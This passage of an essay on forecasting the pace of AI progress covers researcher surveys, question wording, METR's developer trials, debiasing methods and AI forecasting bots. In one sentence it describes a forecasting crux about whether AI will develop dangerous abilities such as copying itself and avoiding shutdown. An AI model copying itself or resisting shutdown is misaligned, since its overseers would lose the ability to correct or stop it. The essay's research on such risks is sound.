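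Many of the later misses occurred because the trend itself changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data that hadn't been used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the recent doubling time of horizons at about 3.5 months, half the original estimate. AI companies' focus on coding could explain the faster doubling, but the same analysis finds a similar change in a broader index from early 2024. Someone who sensibly extended the old trend from 2022 would have underestimated AI capabilities in 2025.

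The speed-up came too late to explain the misses of 2022 and 2023. It also doesn't excuse forecasters who gave it almost no chance, because trends do change. Overprecision best explains these low probabilities. Steinhardt's entrants, Samotsvety and the superforecasters all gave low probabilities to what happened, and the most aggressive model from AI Futures gave a low probability to the speed-up inferred from METR's estimate. Overprecise forecasters should also make large overestimates, as the tournament's participants did when they expected 32 or 60 times too much carbon capture.

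Overprecision can't explain why the AI forecasts so often missed in the same direction. Chance might explain it if the record contains only two or three independent surprises, since three would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. Forecasters may instead have reacted too slowly. After progress sped up, Todd kept his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which resembles the underreaction to strong signals in the laboratory experiments.

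The evidence of a real bias is strongest for superforecasters' predictions about AI benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low in 2021 and 2022, and again in 2025, after they had seen the earlier results. AI Digest's respondents did not tend to guess too low on benchmarks, and company leaders tended to expect too much too soon. A superforecaster's estimate of next year's benchmark scores is therefore probably too low, but the record gives no similar reason to raise a forecast from someone like Omar.

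## What surveys and self-reports reveal

In one survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, and even odds that machines would be able to do every job by 2116. We can't check either forecast yet, but they concern nearly the same event, so they can't both be right. The inconsistency shows how much researchers' answers depend on the question, but not whether they expect change too soon or too late.

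### Every task or every job

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from October 2023, along with an earlier wave from 2022. In 2023, 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to judge feasibility, not adoption.

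The table also includes the first wave, from 2016, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2016 and 2022 results are now dated, and even the 2023 answers predate the reasoning models that sped up progress.

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
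| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Survey forecasts for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but they were 69 years apart in 2023 and 104 years apart in 2022.

In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) listed possible reasons why forecasts for tasks and occupations differed. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have thought about physical work only when they considered occupations, or they may have predicted adoption despite the instructions. The people asked about occupations had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over.

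That last exercise may have mattered because it made people picture a hard case. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Coding and mathematics are among the fields where AI has since advanced fastest. Perhaps AI researchers found it easiest to picture the difficulties of work like their own.

Anyone with a strong sense of when AI will "do everything" can try answering both questions. If their answers are 15 years apart, their impression is too vague to support a confident date.

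### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of their questions about dates. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers in either form, but for machines doing every task, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. Asking for probabilities had also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022.

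Suppose a researcher thinks the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. Even odds of arrival within 34 years then imply a 29% chance within 17 years, so shortening the estimate from 34 years to 17 raises that chance from 29% to 50%. Changing the form of the question had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.4, which is stronger than the single noisy reading of a growth trend in the earlier example (1.86).

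Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to arrive at 2047. Schonger and Sele's students did better when estimating a time than a quantity, but they were working from a known growth rate, so their success is little help here.

The analysts' choices also affect the forecast date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst must use judgment both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves. When combining answers, for example, if three researchers name 2030, 2040 and 2150, their median is 2040 but their average is 2073.

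Changes between AI Impacts surveys are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because the questions stayed much the same. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. But the 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two forms of question, so someone who compares two surveys with different wording could easily see a change of mind where there was none, or miss a real one.

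In 2023, 60% of the researchers said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said the first half. Most respondents in 2016 and 2022 also said the second half was faster. Progress may have been accelerating throughout, or recent advances may be easier to remember.

Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they joined it. If each area continued at the same speed, the median one would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years they gave for machines to do every task, and the small difference makes sense because machines can't do every task until the slowest area catches up. The 19-year figure is much harder to reconcile with the 93 years they gave for every occupation.

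### A problem of Millennium Prize rank

The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem of that kind in 27 years, in 2050. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. By November 2026, AI had solved at least one Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, and hundreds of other important open problems.

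The researchers expected a wait of about 30 years, but it took 21 months. If the chance of success were the same each year, even odds of a solution within 30 years would imply only about a 4% chance of one within 21 months. The error is even larger under the definition Grace and colleagues used in 2023, which counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. If the 2024 survey used the same definition, AI reached the milestone by about the autumn of 2025, within a year of the survey.

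This is one milestone among dozens, and people discuss it because the miss was so large. But for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 comparison, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than researchers had in 2016, which suggests that many of the 2016 dates were too early. The December 2024 survey therefore doesn't justify making every expert's date decades earlier, but it does show that when an AI researcher feels a result is a generation away, it may be only a year or two away.

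### What LEAP asked

The wording of a question can also mislead readers of the answers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave members of its LEAP panel three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The Institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

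LEAP had actually asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world. Critics, including titotal, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Members with very different views could have answered 23%. One might have been certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, which would leave no chance of a majority. Another might have thought there was a 46% chance that half the panel would choose it and a 54% chance that nobody would, which also averages 23%. The Institute corrected its report to describe the 23% as an expected share of the panel.

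One critic also argued that even the slow scenario came close to AGI. If so, members who expected much less progress still had to choose it as the best match. Ruth would have chosen "slow", and a reader could have concluded that she expects far more progress than she does.

LEAP worded a later question more carefully, asking members in April and May 2026 for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert said 80%. Assuming that it did happen, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. An 80% chance that it happens, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, give a 40% chance by 2050, so it is wrong to report without that assumption that experts expect AGI by 2050.

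The same survey was the first in which LEAP repeated a question, so it shows how members' views had changed since summer 2025. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. LEAP didn't ask for dates, but people who expect a bigger impact by 2040 in effect expect any given impact sooner.

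| Group | Average rating, 2025 | Average rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The expert and superforecaster figures come from 264 people who answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. About 74% of them stayed within one point of their earlier rating, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. Superforecasters' ratings changed the most, and the gap between them and the experts roughly halved.

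A predictable series of rises like this would be a sign of bias, but a single rise is not. Members may already have been too cautious about the near future, because before the survey closed, METR had measured an 80% time horizon close to the one they expected by the end of 2026.

Forecasters who expect AI to reach a milestone early don't always think the milestone is important. In another LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. The Institute's summary described superforecasters as the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many who gave early dates also thought the result would mean little. The benchmark has many questions about weather, sport and finance, where access to data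 helps most, and AI systems get repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation, but it quotes the superforecasters' own explanations.

### Who answers, and what they think their peers believe

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. If the other 85% would have given a milestone a probability 10 points lower on average, the true average for the field would be 8.5 points below the published one.

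Grace and colleagues looked for a difference between the people who answered their survey and those who didn't, and found little sign of one. They paid people to take part and revealed little about the subject beforehand, and most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey. Optimists may still have been more likely to enter the field.

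Average forecasts also depend on who responds. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the rest did, so a change in their share of respondents could move the average date even if no one changed their mind. LEAP's public panel consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies. The Forecasting Research Institute weights their answers to match the American population, but the weighting doesn't correct for their higher engagement.

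Without surveys, people have to guess what experts think, and even experts can misjudge their own peers. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people from several fields how likely it was that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what median answer they expected from their own group. The 18 experts in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their group's median was 50%. Seven professional forecasters guessed too high, at about 30% when their median was 15%. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics were nearly right, with a guess of 33% and a median of 35%.

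The AI experts may have kept quiet about views they thought unusual, so each underestimated how common those views were. Or they may have guessed the profession's views correctly but overlooked that people who agree to take a survey on digital minds may differ from the rest of the profession. Caviola and Saad mention both explanations and draw no firm conclusion. The groups were small, and the question was about consciousness, which people may discuss less openly than timelines.

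AI researchers may also misjudge one another's views on timelines. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would do every task, only 10% said "a lot", although the actual forecasts varied enormously. A researcher who bases his forecast on what his colleagues seem to believe needs to know whether they told him or he inferred it from their silence.

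### Can people feel a speed-up?

Many people judge the pace of AI by their own experience instead of by experts' forecasts. Polls are a poor guide to these impressions. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the 22-point spread may not reflect any difference in opinion. "Too fast" also depends on what people want, so someone could think that AI is improving slowly and still find it too fast for schools or courts to handle.

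People who use AI at work can misjudge how much time it saves them, even though they can compare days with and without it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, deciding at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

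A task that took 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Their estimates had been off by 43 percentage points before the trial, and doing the work reduced the error by only four points.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Plausible values range from 2% to 39%, and METR studied a small group working on large, familiar projects with tools that are now old. The trial is therefore poor evidence about how much AI helps developers today. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they did is harder to dismiss, because they knew their projects and had just done the work. Perhaps they thought AI made them faster because it made the work feel easier.

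Lifland and colleagues report that METR's 2026 follow-up, which used later tools, found developers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI makes half of all developers 1.1 times as fast and the other half twice as fast, for an average of 1.55. If everyone in the first half takes part but only a fifth of the second half does, the average among participants is 1.25. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them. But the example assumes that developers who expect large gains actually get them. The first trial's results make that uncertain, although people who overestimate their gains may still know whether they gain more than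 their colleagues.

People inside AI companies report much larger gains. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of 4 on average. If they overestimated as much as METR's developers had, the true figure would be about 2.7. This is higher than other estimates partly because people are measuring different things. If coding takes up half of someone's working time, doing it four times as fast makes them only 1.6 times as productive overall. A private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the speed-up of all AI research labour at a factor of 1.7.

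Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the trend in their answers is still informative unless the exaggeration has been growing. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Subtracting one, as in the AI Futures forecasts, gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, or a doubling about every two months before further adjustments.

Their argument works if the staff exaggerate the benefit. Someone who always overstates it by half reports 0.25 when the truth is 0.17, and 3 when the truth is 2, so the reported and true benefits both grow 12-fold. The argument fails if the staff exaggerate their speed, as METR's developers did. If they exaggerated it by a constant factor of 1.5, the first answer of 1.25 would really have been a slowdown, to 0.83, and no doubling time could be calculated. With a factor of 1.2, the true speed-up would have risen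 from 1.04 to 3.33, and the benefit would have doubled every 1.2 months. Exaggerating speed by a constant factor can therefore make the benefit appear to grow more slowly than it did, and a small error in the first answer can greatly change the doubling time.

Scientists outside the AI companies are optimistic too. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who responded, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, mostly because it helps them finish research tasks faster. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI, and the respondents had chosen to use its product. Even if AI does speed up these tasks, discovery may speed up by less, because experiments and other steps can still hold it back.

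Omar may use AI all day and feel that he works three times as fast, while Ruth may have tried it twice and felt that it wasted her time. Either could replace that feeling with a measurement by tossing a coin before each suitable task to decide whether to use AI, and timing the work. Even an accurate result would show only how much today's tools help one person with one kind of work. To learn how fast AI is improving, they would have to repeat the exercise with later tools and comparable tasks.

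## Trials of methods for correcting forecasts

Ruth and Omar can time their own work, but to improve a forecast about the next ten years before anyone knows the answer, they need a method that has improved other forecasts. Researchers have tested several such methods, mostly on quiz questions or on events a few months away, and some of the results apply to transformative change better than others.

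### Reasons against one's own answer

The easiest method is to write down why your answer might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested it on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people chose answers to ten questions and gave the probability that each was right. They then did the same for ten more questions, but first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer. Listing reasons made their probabilities much better calibrated, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in probabilities of 90% or more.

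A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, some wrote a reason for it, some a reason against it, and some one of each. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway. Writing a contrary reason improved calibration. Writing one of each helped too little to rule out chance, perhaps because people often wrote a contrary reason that merely qualified the supporting one.

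The improvement was modest. Across all three groups, the typical gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers fell from about 12 percentage points to about 10, though that average includes the people who wrote only supporting reasons. Writing contrary reasons also proved difficult, and 11 of the 66 people who had to do so wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

So if Omar writes "progress might slow, but probably not for long", he has done little to correct his forecast. He would do better with a reason that stands on its own, such as the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work. Ruth could write that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. A contrary reason may help less with forecasts than with quizzes, where it can remind people of a fact they had half forgotten. But Hirt and Markman found a similar benefit when people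 explained an alternative outcome.

### Training and feedback

The largest trials come from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The project randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average estimates from several sources, extend trends and watch for overconfidence.

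The table shows average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half of theirs. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
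| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training reduced the error scores of people working alone by about 8%, and the Good Judgment Project found that it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments, which is a good result for 45 minutes of training. Working in a team helped more. The superforecasters' scores aren't evidence for a method in the same way, because the project chose them for their first-year results before putting them in teams together.

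Forecasts improved more from waiting for news than from training. The scores of untrained people working alone improved from 0.230 in the first week to 0.130 in the last. In the first week, they did little better than someone who said 50% every time, although the average question stayed open for only 102 days. The comparison is rough because some questions had more than two possible answers, but it suggests that ordinary forecasters can predict little even a few months ahead.

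In 2017, Don Moore and colleagues analysed three years of the tournament. They found that forecasters were overconfident by only about three percentage points, mostly in their most confident forecasts, and that training reduced their overconfidence. People who forecast whether events will happen by a given date, and who receive scores, can therefore be much better calibrated than the executives who gave ranges for the stock market.

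Feedback seems to improve calibration only in certain forms. Koriat and colleagues describe a programme in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and got feedback on their calibration after each one. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it didn't carry over to questions with different content. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that learning only whether each answer was right doesn't improve calibration. Measuring one person's calibration often takes 100 or more answers, so someone who makes ten dated forecasts about AI each year would need at least a decade to collect enough.

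### Past cases and plain trends

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for applying the outside view to large projects. Its main advocate is the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. A planner first records how far similar finished projects went over budget, then raises the new estimate by enough to have covered the overruns on a chosen share of those projects. British guidance from 2004, which drew on Flyvbjerg's data, told planners to add 40% to the estimate for a rail project if they wanted an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% if they wanted an 80% chance. For a planned tram line in Edinburgh, this raised an estimate of £255 million to £357 million for an even chance, or £400 million for an 80% chance.

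In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with standard project forecasting methods, using data from real projects. It gave the best forecasts of both cost and duration. Similarly, when Buehler and colleagues had students base their predictions on past assignments, the students no longer finished later than predicted, on average. Both approaches correct an error that similar projects share.

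There are far fewer past cases of transformative change than of railways. Suppose Ruth finds five comparable technologies, and none of them transformed daily life within ten years. If a quarter of all such technologies did so, a sample of five would still include no fast ones 24% of the time, so her cases are weak evidence against a probability of 25%. Omar would add that none of the five could help design its own successor.

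Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a trend line, which needs only the history of one quantity. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts in earlier research also struggled to beat extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic conditions. These comparisons don't test whether people forecast better after looking at a trend. The Good Judgment Project's training included extending trends, but Mellers and colleagues tested the training only as a whole. Extrapolation can mislead when the trend itself changes, which made many sensible forecasts about AI too low in 2025.

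### Averaging forecasts

Averaging forecasts works best when the forecasters are accurate and make different mistakes. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describe a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots. In spring 2026, two bots together did better than one, but combining more than about ten made the forecasts worse.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) shows how large that loss can be. Metaculus scores one team against another as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. The ten best bots combined scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 combined scored −12.08. On yes-or-no questions, those scores would mean that the ten best typically gave the actual outcome a probability 0.3% lower than the professionals did, and the full group typically gave it one 11% lower. Omar shouldn't expect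 to improve his forecast by averaging it with everything he reads online.

Forecasters benefit from sharing their reasons as well as their numbers. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, some people worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed. They were more accurate than people who saw no other forecasts, but less accurate than teams whose members could discuss the question. However, people who persuade one another also come to share errors, which forecasters can limit by writing down their own numbers before the discussion.

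None of this would have corrected the superforecasters' low forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2022, because the group's median was also too low.

### Structured disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in the spring of 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued in writing and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most would have answers by 2030.

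The median concerned participant started with a 25% probability of catastrophe and ended with 20%. The median sceptic started with 0.10% and ended with 0.12%. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. This narrowing overstates the effect of the arguments, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

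One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, the Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap to 21.5 points.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Earlier, in the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion had also hardly moved either side, despite incentives to share the best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

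These projects were about catastrophe, but part of the disagreement was about pace. Both groups put the probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. But when the Institute asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups used an outside view, but with different reference classes. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

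The failure to converge doesn't show which side was wrong, but the project produced a list of questions with set resolution dates on which both sides had given forecasts. It also found that some popular topics, including AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities, would do little to settle the disagreement about catastrophe. Those topics may be more useful to Ruth and Omar, who disagree about the pace of change. Before arguing about the next benchmark result, they could each say how much a good or bad score would change their forecast, and choose another topic if neither forecast would change.

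### Help from AI forecasters

By late 2026, AI systems forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people do. In Metaculus' contest, the ten best bots scored −20 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The last two differences could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer contest.

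The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark. It acknowledged that the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024, so the comparison with newer AI systems was an estimate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using the 2024 predictions as the baseline. The objection is fair, despite the company's commercial interest. The Institute planned to collect new predictions in the autumn.

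Another objection is that some questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants, including the superforecasters and the best AI system, had reliably beaten that price. On those questions, parity between the superforecasters and the best AI system may mean little more than that both stayed close to the market price.

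AI forecasters have a worse record at predicting AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI forecasters and found that they also did significantly worse on conditional questions. Many questions about the pace of change are conditional, such as how fast the economy would grow if AI could do most work.

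An AI forecast can also assume an answer to the main question, which here is whether AI will greatly speed up progress. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts are close, but the first system's explanation described the goal as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Someone who expects that acceleration would need a different forecast, and the agreement doesn't show how likely the acceleration is.

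People can also use AI to improve their own judgment. In one trial, 991 people answered forecasting questions with an AI assistant, and those with a more advanced assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one. That trial measured accuracy while people had the AI, whereas *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested what they retained once they no longer had it.

In that experiment, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each cell was cancerous. They practised with feedback, then with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally took a test without feedback or the AI. Everyone used the same AI, but three groups saw its answers in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and often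 close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its verdicts, without probabilities.

Only the cautious version improved people's calibration. The typical gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, while the other two groups hardly changed. The AI was accurate enough to justify near-certainty, but the novices were right only about 70% of the time. Those given the cautious version seem to have learned mainly to give less extreme answers, because they improved no more than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

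The same lesson might help Ruth if she says 2% or Omar if he says 98%, but it could harm someone who is already too cautious. Unlike people forecasting transformative change, the novices in the experiment judged hundreds of similar pictures and had received immediate feedback on 100 of them.

### From months to decades

Most of these trials used questions that could be answered within a year or so. Some forecasting habits that work well over that period may fail over decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than people expect.

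Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month until it happens. A forecaster who predicts "no change" will be right 94% of the time over three months but only 9% over ten years. Someone who learned forecasting on three-month questions could therefore acquire a habit of predicting "no change" that would make their ten-year forecasts nearly always wrong.

The methods encourage this habit. One version of the Good Judgment Project's training included a warning against predicting too much change. Metaculus gives its bots a prompt with instructions to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". In its spring contest, 67% of the yes-or-no questions did resolve as no. An AI forecaster with such a prompt isn't an independent check on Ruth's view.

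Tetlock and colleagues provide a rare test over longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and well-informed generalists for the probability that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022, every period had ended. Specialists had been more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders, even over short periods. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as the forecasts looked further ahead.

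This suggests that knowledge of a subject can slow the loss of accuracy, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to forecast further ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose quantities that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They also describe their samples as small, their measure of expertise as inadequate and the forecasters' schedule as rushed. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers counted Iran as having acquired nuclear weapons, and disappeared when they imagined that a nuclear war had happened. No one has run a comparable test on transformative change, and Davies and Roy-Stang still list trials of debiasing methods in AI settings as future research.

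Tetlock and colleagues also discuss an error that a forecaster can correct without waiting for the outcome. People tend to underestimate how quickly the chance of an event adds up over time. If the chance is f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

Suppose Ruth gives a new technology a 50% chance of arriving within five years and a 60% chance within 25. If the yearly chance stayed constant, 50% within five years would mean 97% within 25. Her figures imply a yearly chance of about 13% for the first five years and only about 1% after that. She might have a good reason, such as expecting investment to stop if the technology doesn't arrive soon. But if she has never thought about the later years, she has probably adjusted too little from her first number.

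### A procedure for one forecast of pace

The methods with the best support can be applied in a natural order, but no one has tested the whole sequence, and the gains from each step may overlap. Suppose AI's time horizon is 20 hours, and Omar is 90% sure it will reach 160 hours within a year.

1. Write a question that someone else could grade, and express any growth as a doubling time. Omar's forecast requires three doublings in 12 months. Schonger and Sele's students underestimated growth much less when they saw doubling times, so this step counters exponential growth bias.

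2. Find out what similar past cases or a plain trend would predict before considering the details. If the horizon has been doubling every four months, the trend reaches 160 hours exactly at the deadline. The chance is then about 50% if the trend is as likely to speed up as to slow down. The evidence is the record of reference-class forecasting on large projects and the difficulty forecasters have had in beating trends. This step counters the planning fallacy and the pull of a persuasive story.

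3. Adjust for the details, then write down a separate reason why the adjusted answer might be wrong. Omar might move up to 80% because he has seen signs of acceleration, then down to 70% because the newest measurements are the least reliable. Koriat and colleagues found that contrary reasons reduced overconfidence and supporting ones didn't.

4. Give a probability for a later date too, and check that the two fit. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 160 hours in 21 months. If Omar says 70% for one year and 72% for two, he is implying that a horizon that misses the first date has a 93% chance of missing the second. This step counters the tendency to underestimate how chances add up over time. Its support comes from arithmetic and from experiments that found the error, not from a trial of the remedy.

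5. Ask a few people with good records to forecast separately, average the answers, and then discuss the reasons. If three others say 40%, 50% and 60%, the average with Omar's 70% is 55%. Mellers and colleagues' teams and Metaculus' bots provide the evidence. Averaging counters scatter, and discussion can supply arguments that one person has missed, but neither will remove a bias that the whole group shares. A good AI forecaster can be one of the group, especially for a question that resolves within months.

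6. Keep the forecast with many others that resolve soon, and check them together. If only 60% of the events to which Omar gave 80% have happened, he should make his next forecasts of that kind less extreme. This counters overprecision. The evidence comes from calibration training, where most of the gain followed the first round of feedback but didn't carry over to other subjects, so Omar should practise on questions about AI.

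## When a known bias is a reason to change one's mind

Suppose Omar has joined a company where nearly everyone expects AGI within three years, and he reads scenarios about it for pleasure. Ruth knows that colleagues and stories can both make rapid change seem more likely than it is, so she concludes that he is wrong. Omar replies that her view comes from exponential growth bias and a wish for a quiet life. Each is using a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by explaining why someone holds it. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in disputes about morality, mathematics, free will and religion.

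### From "biased" to "false"

Ruth's argument has four steps:

1. Omar expects rapid change because his colleagues do.
2. They would have persuaded him whether or not it was coming.
3. So his belief is no evidence that it is coming.
4. So it isn't coming.

The last step doesn't follow. Suppose Ruth gave rapid change a 20% chance before she heard Omar's opinion, and nine in ten people who join his company come to expect it whether or not it is coming. His belief then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she should stay at 20%. She would have a reason to go lower only if his colleagues were more likely to persuade him when they were wrong than when they were right.

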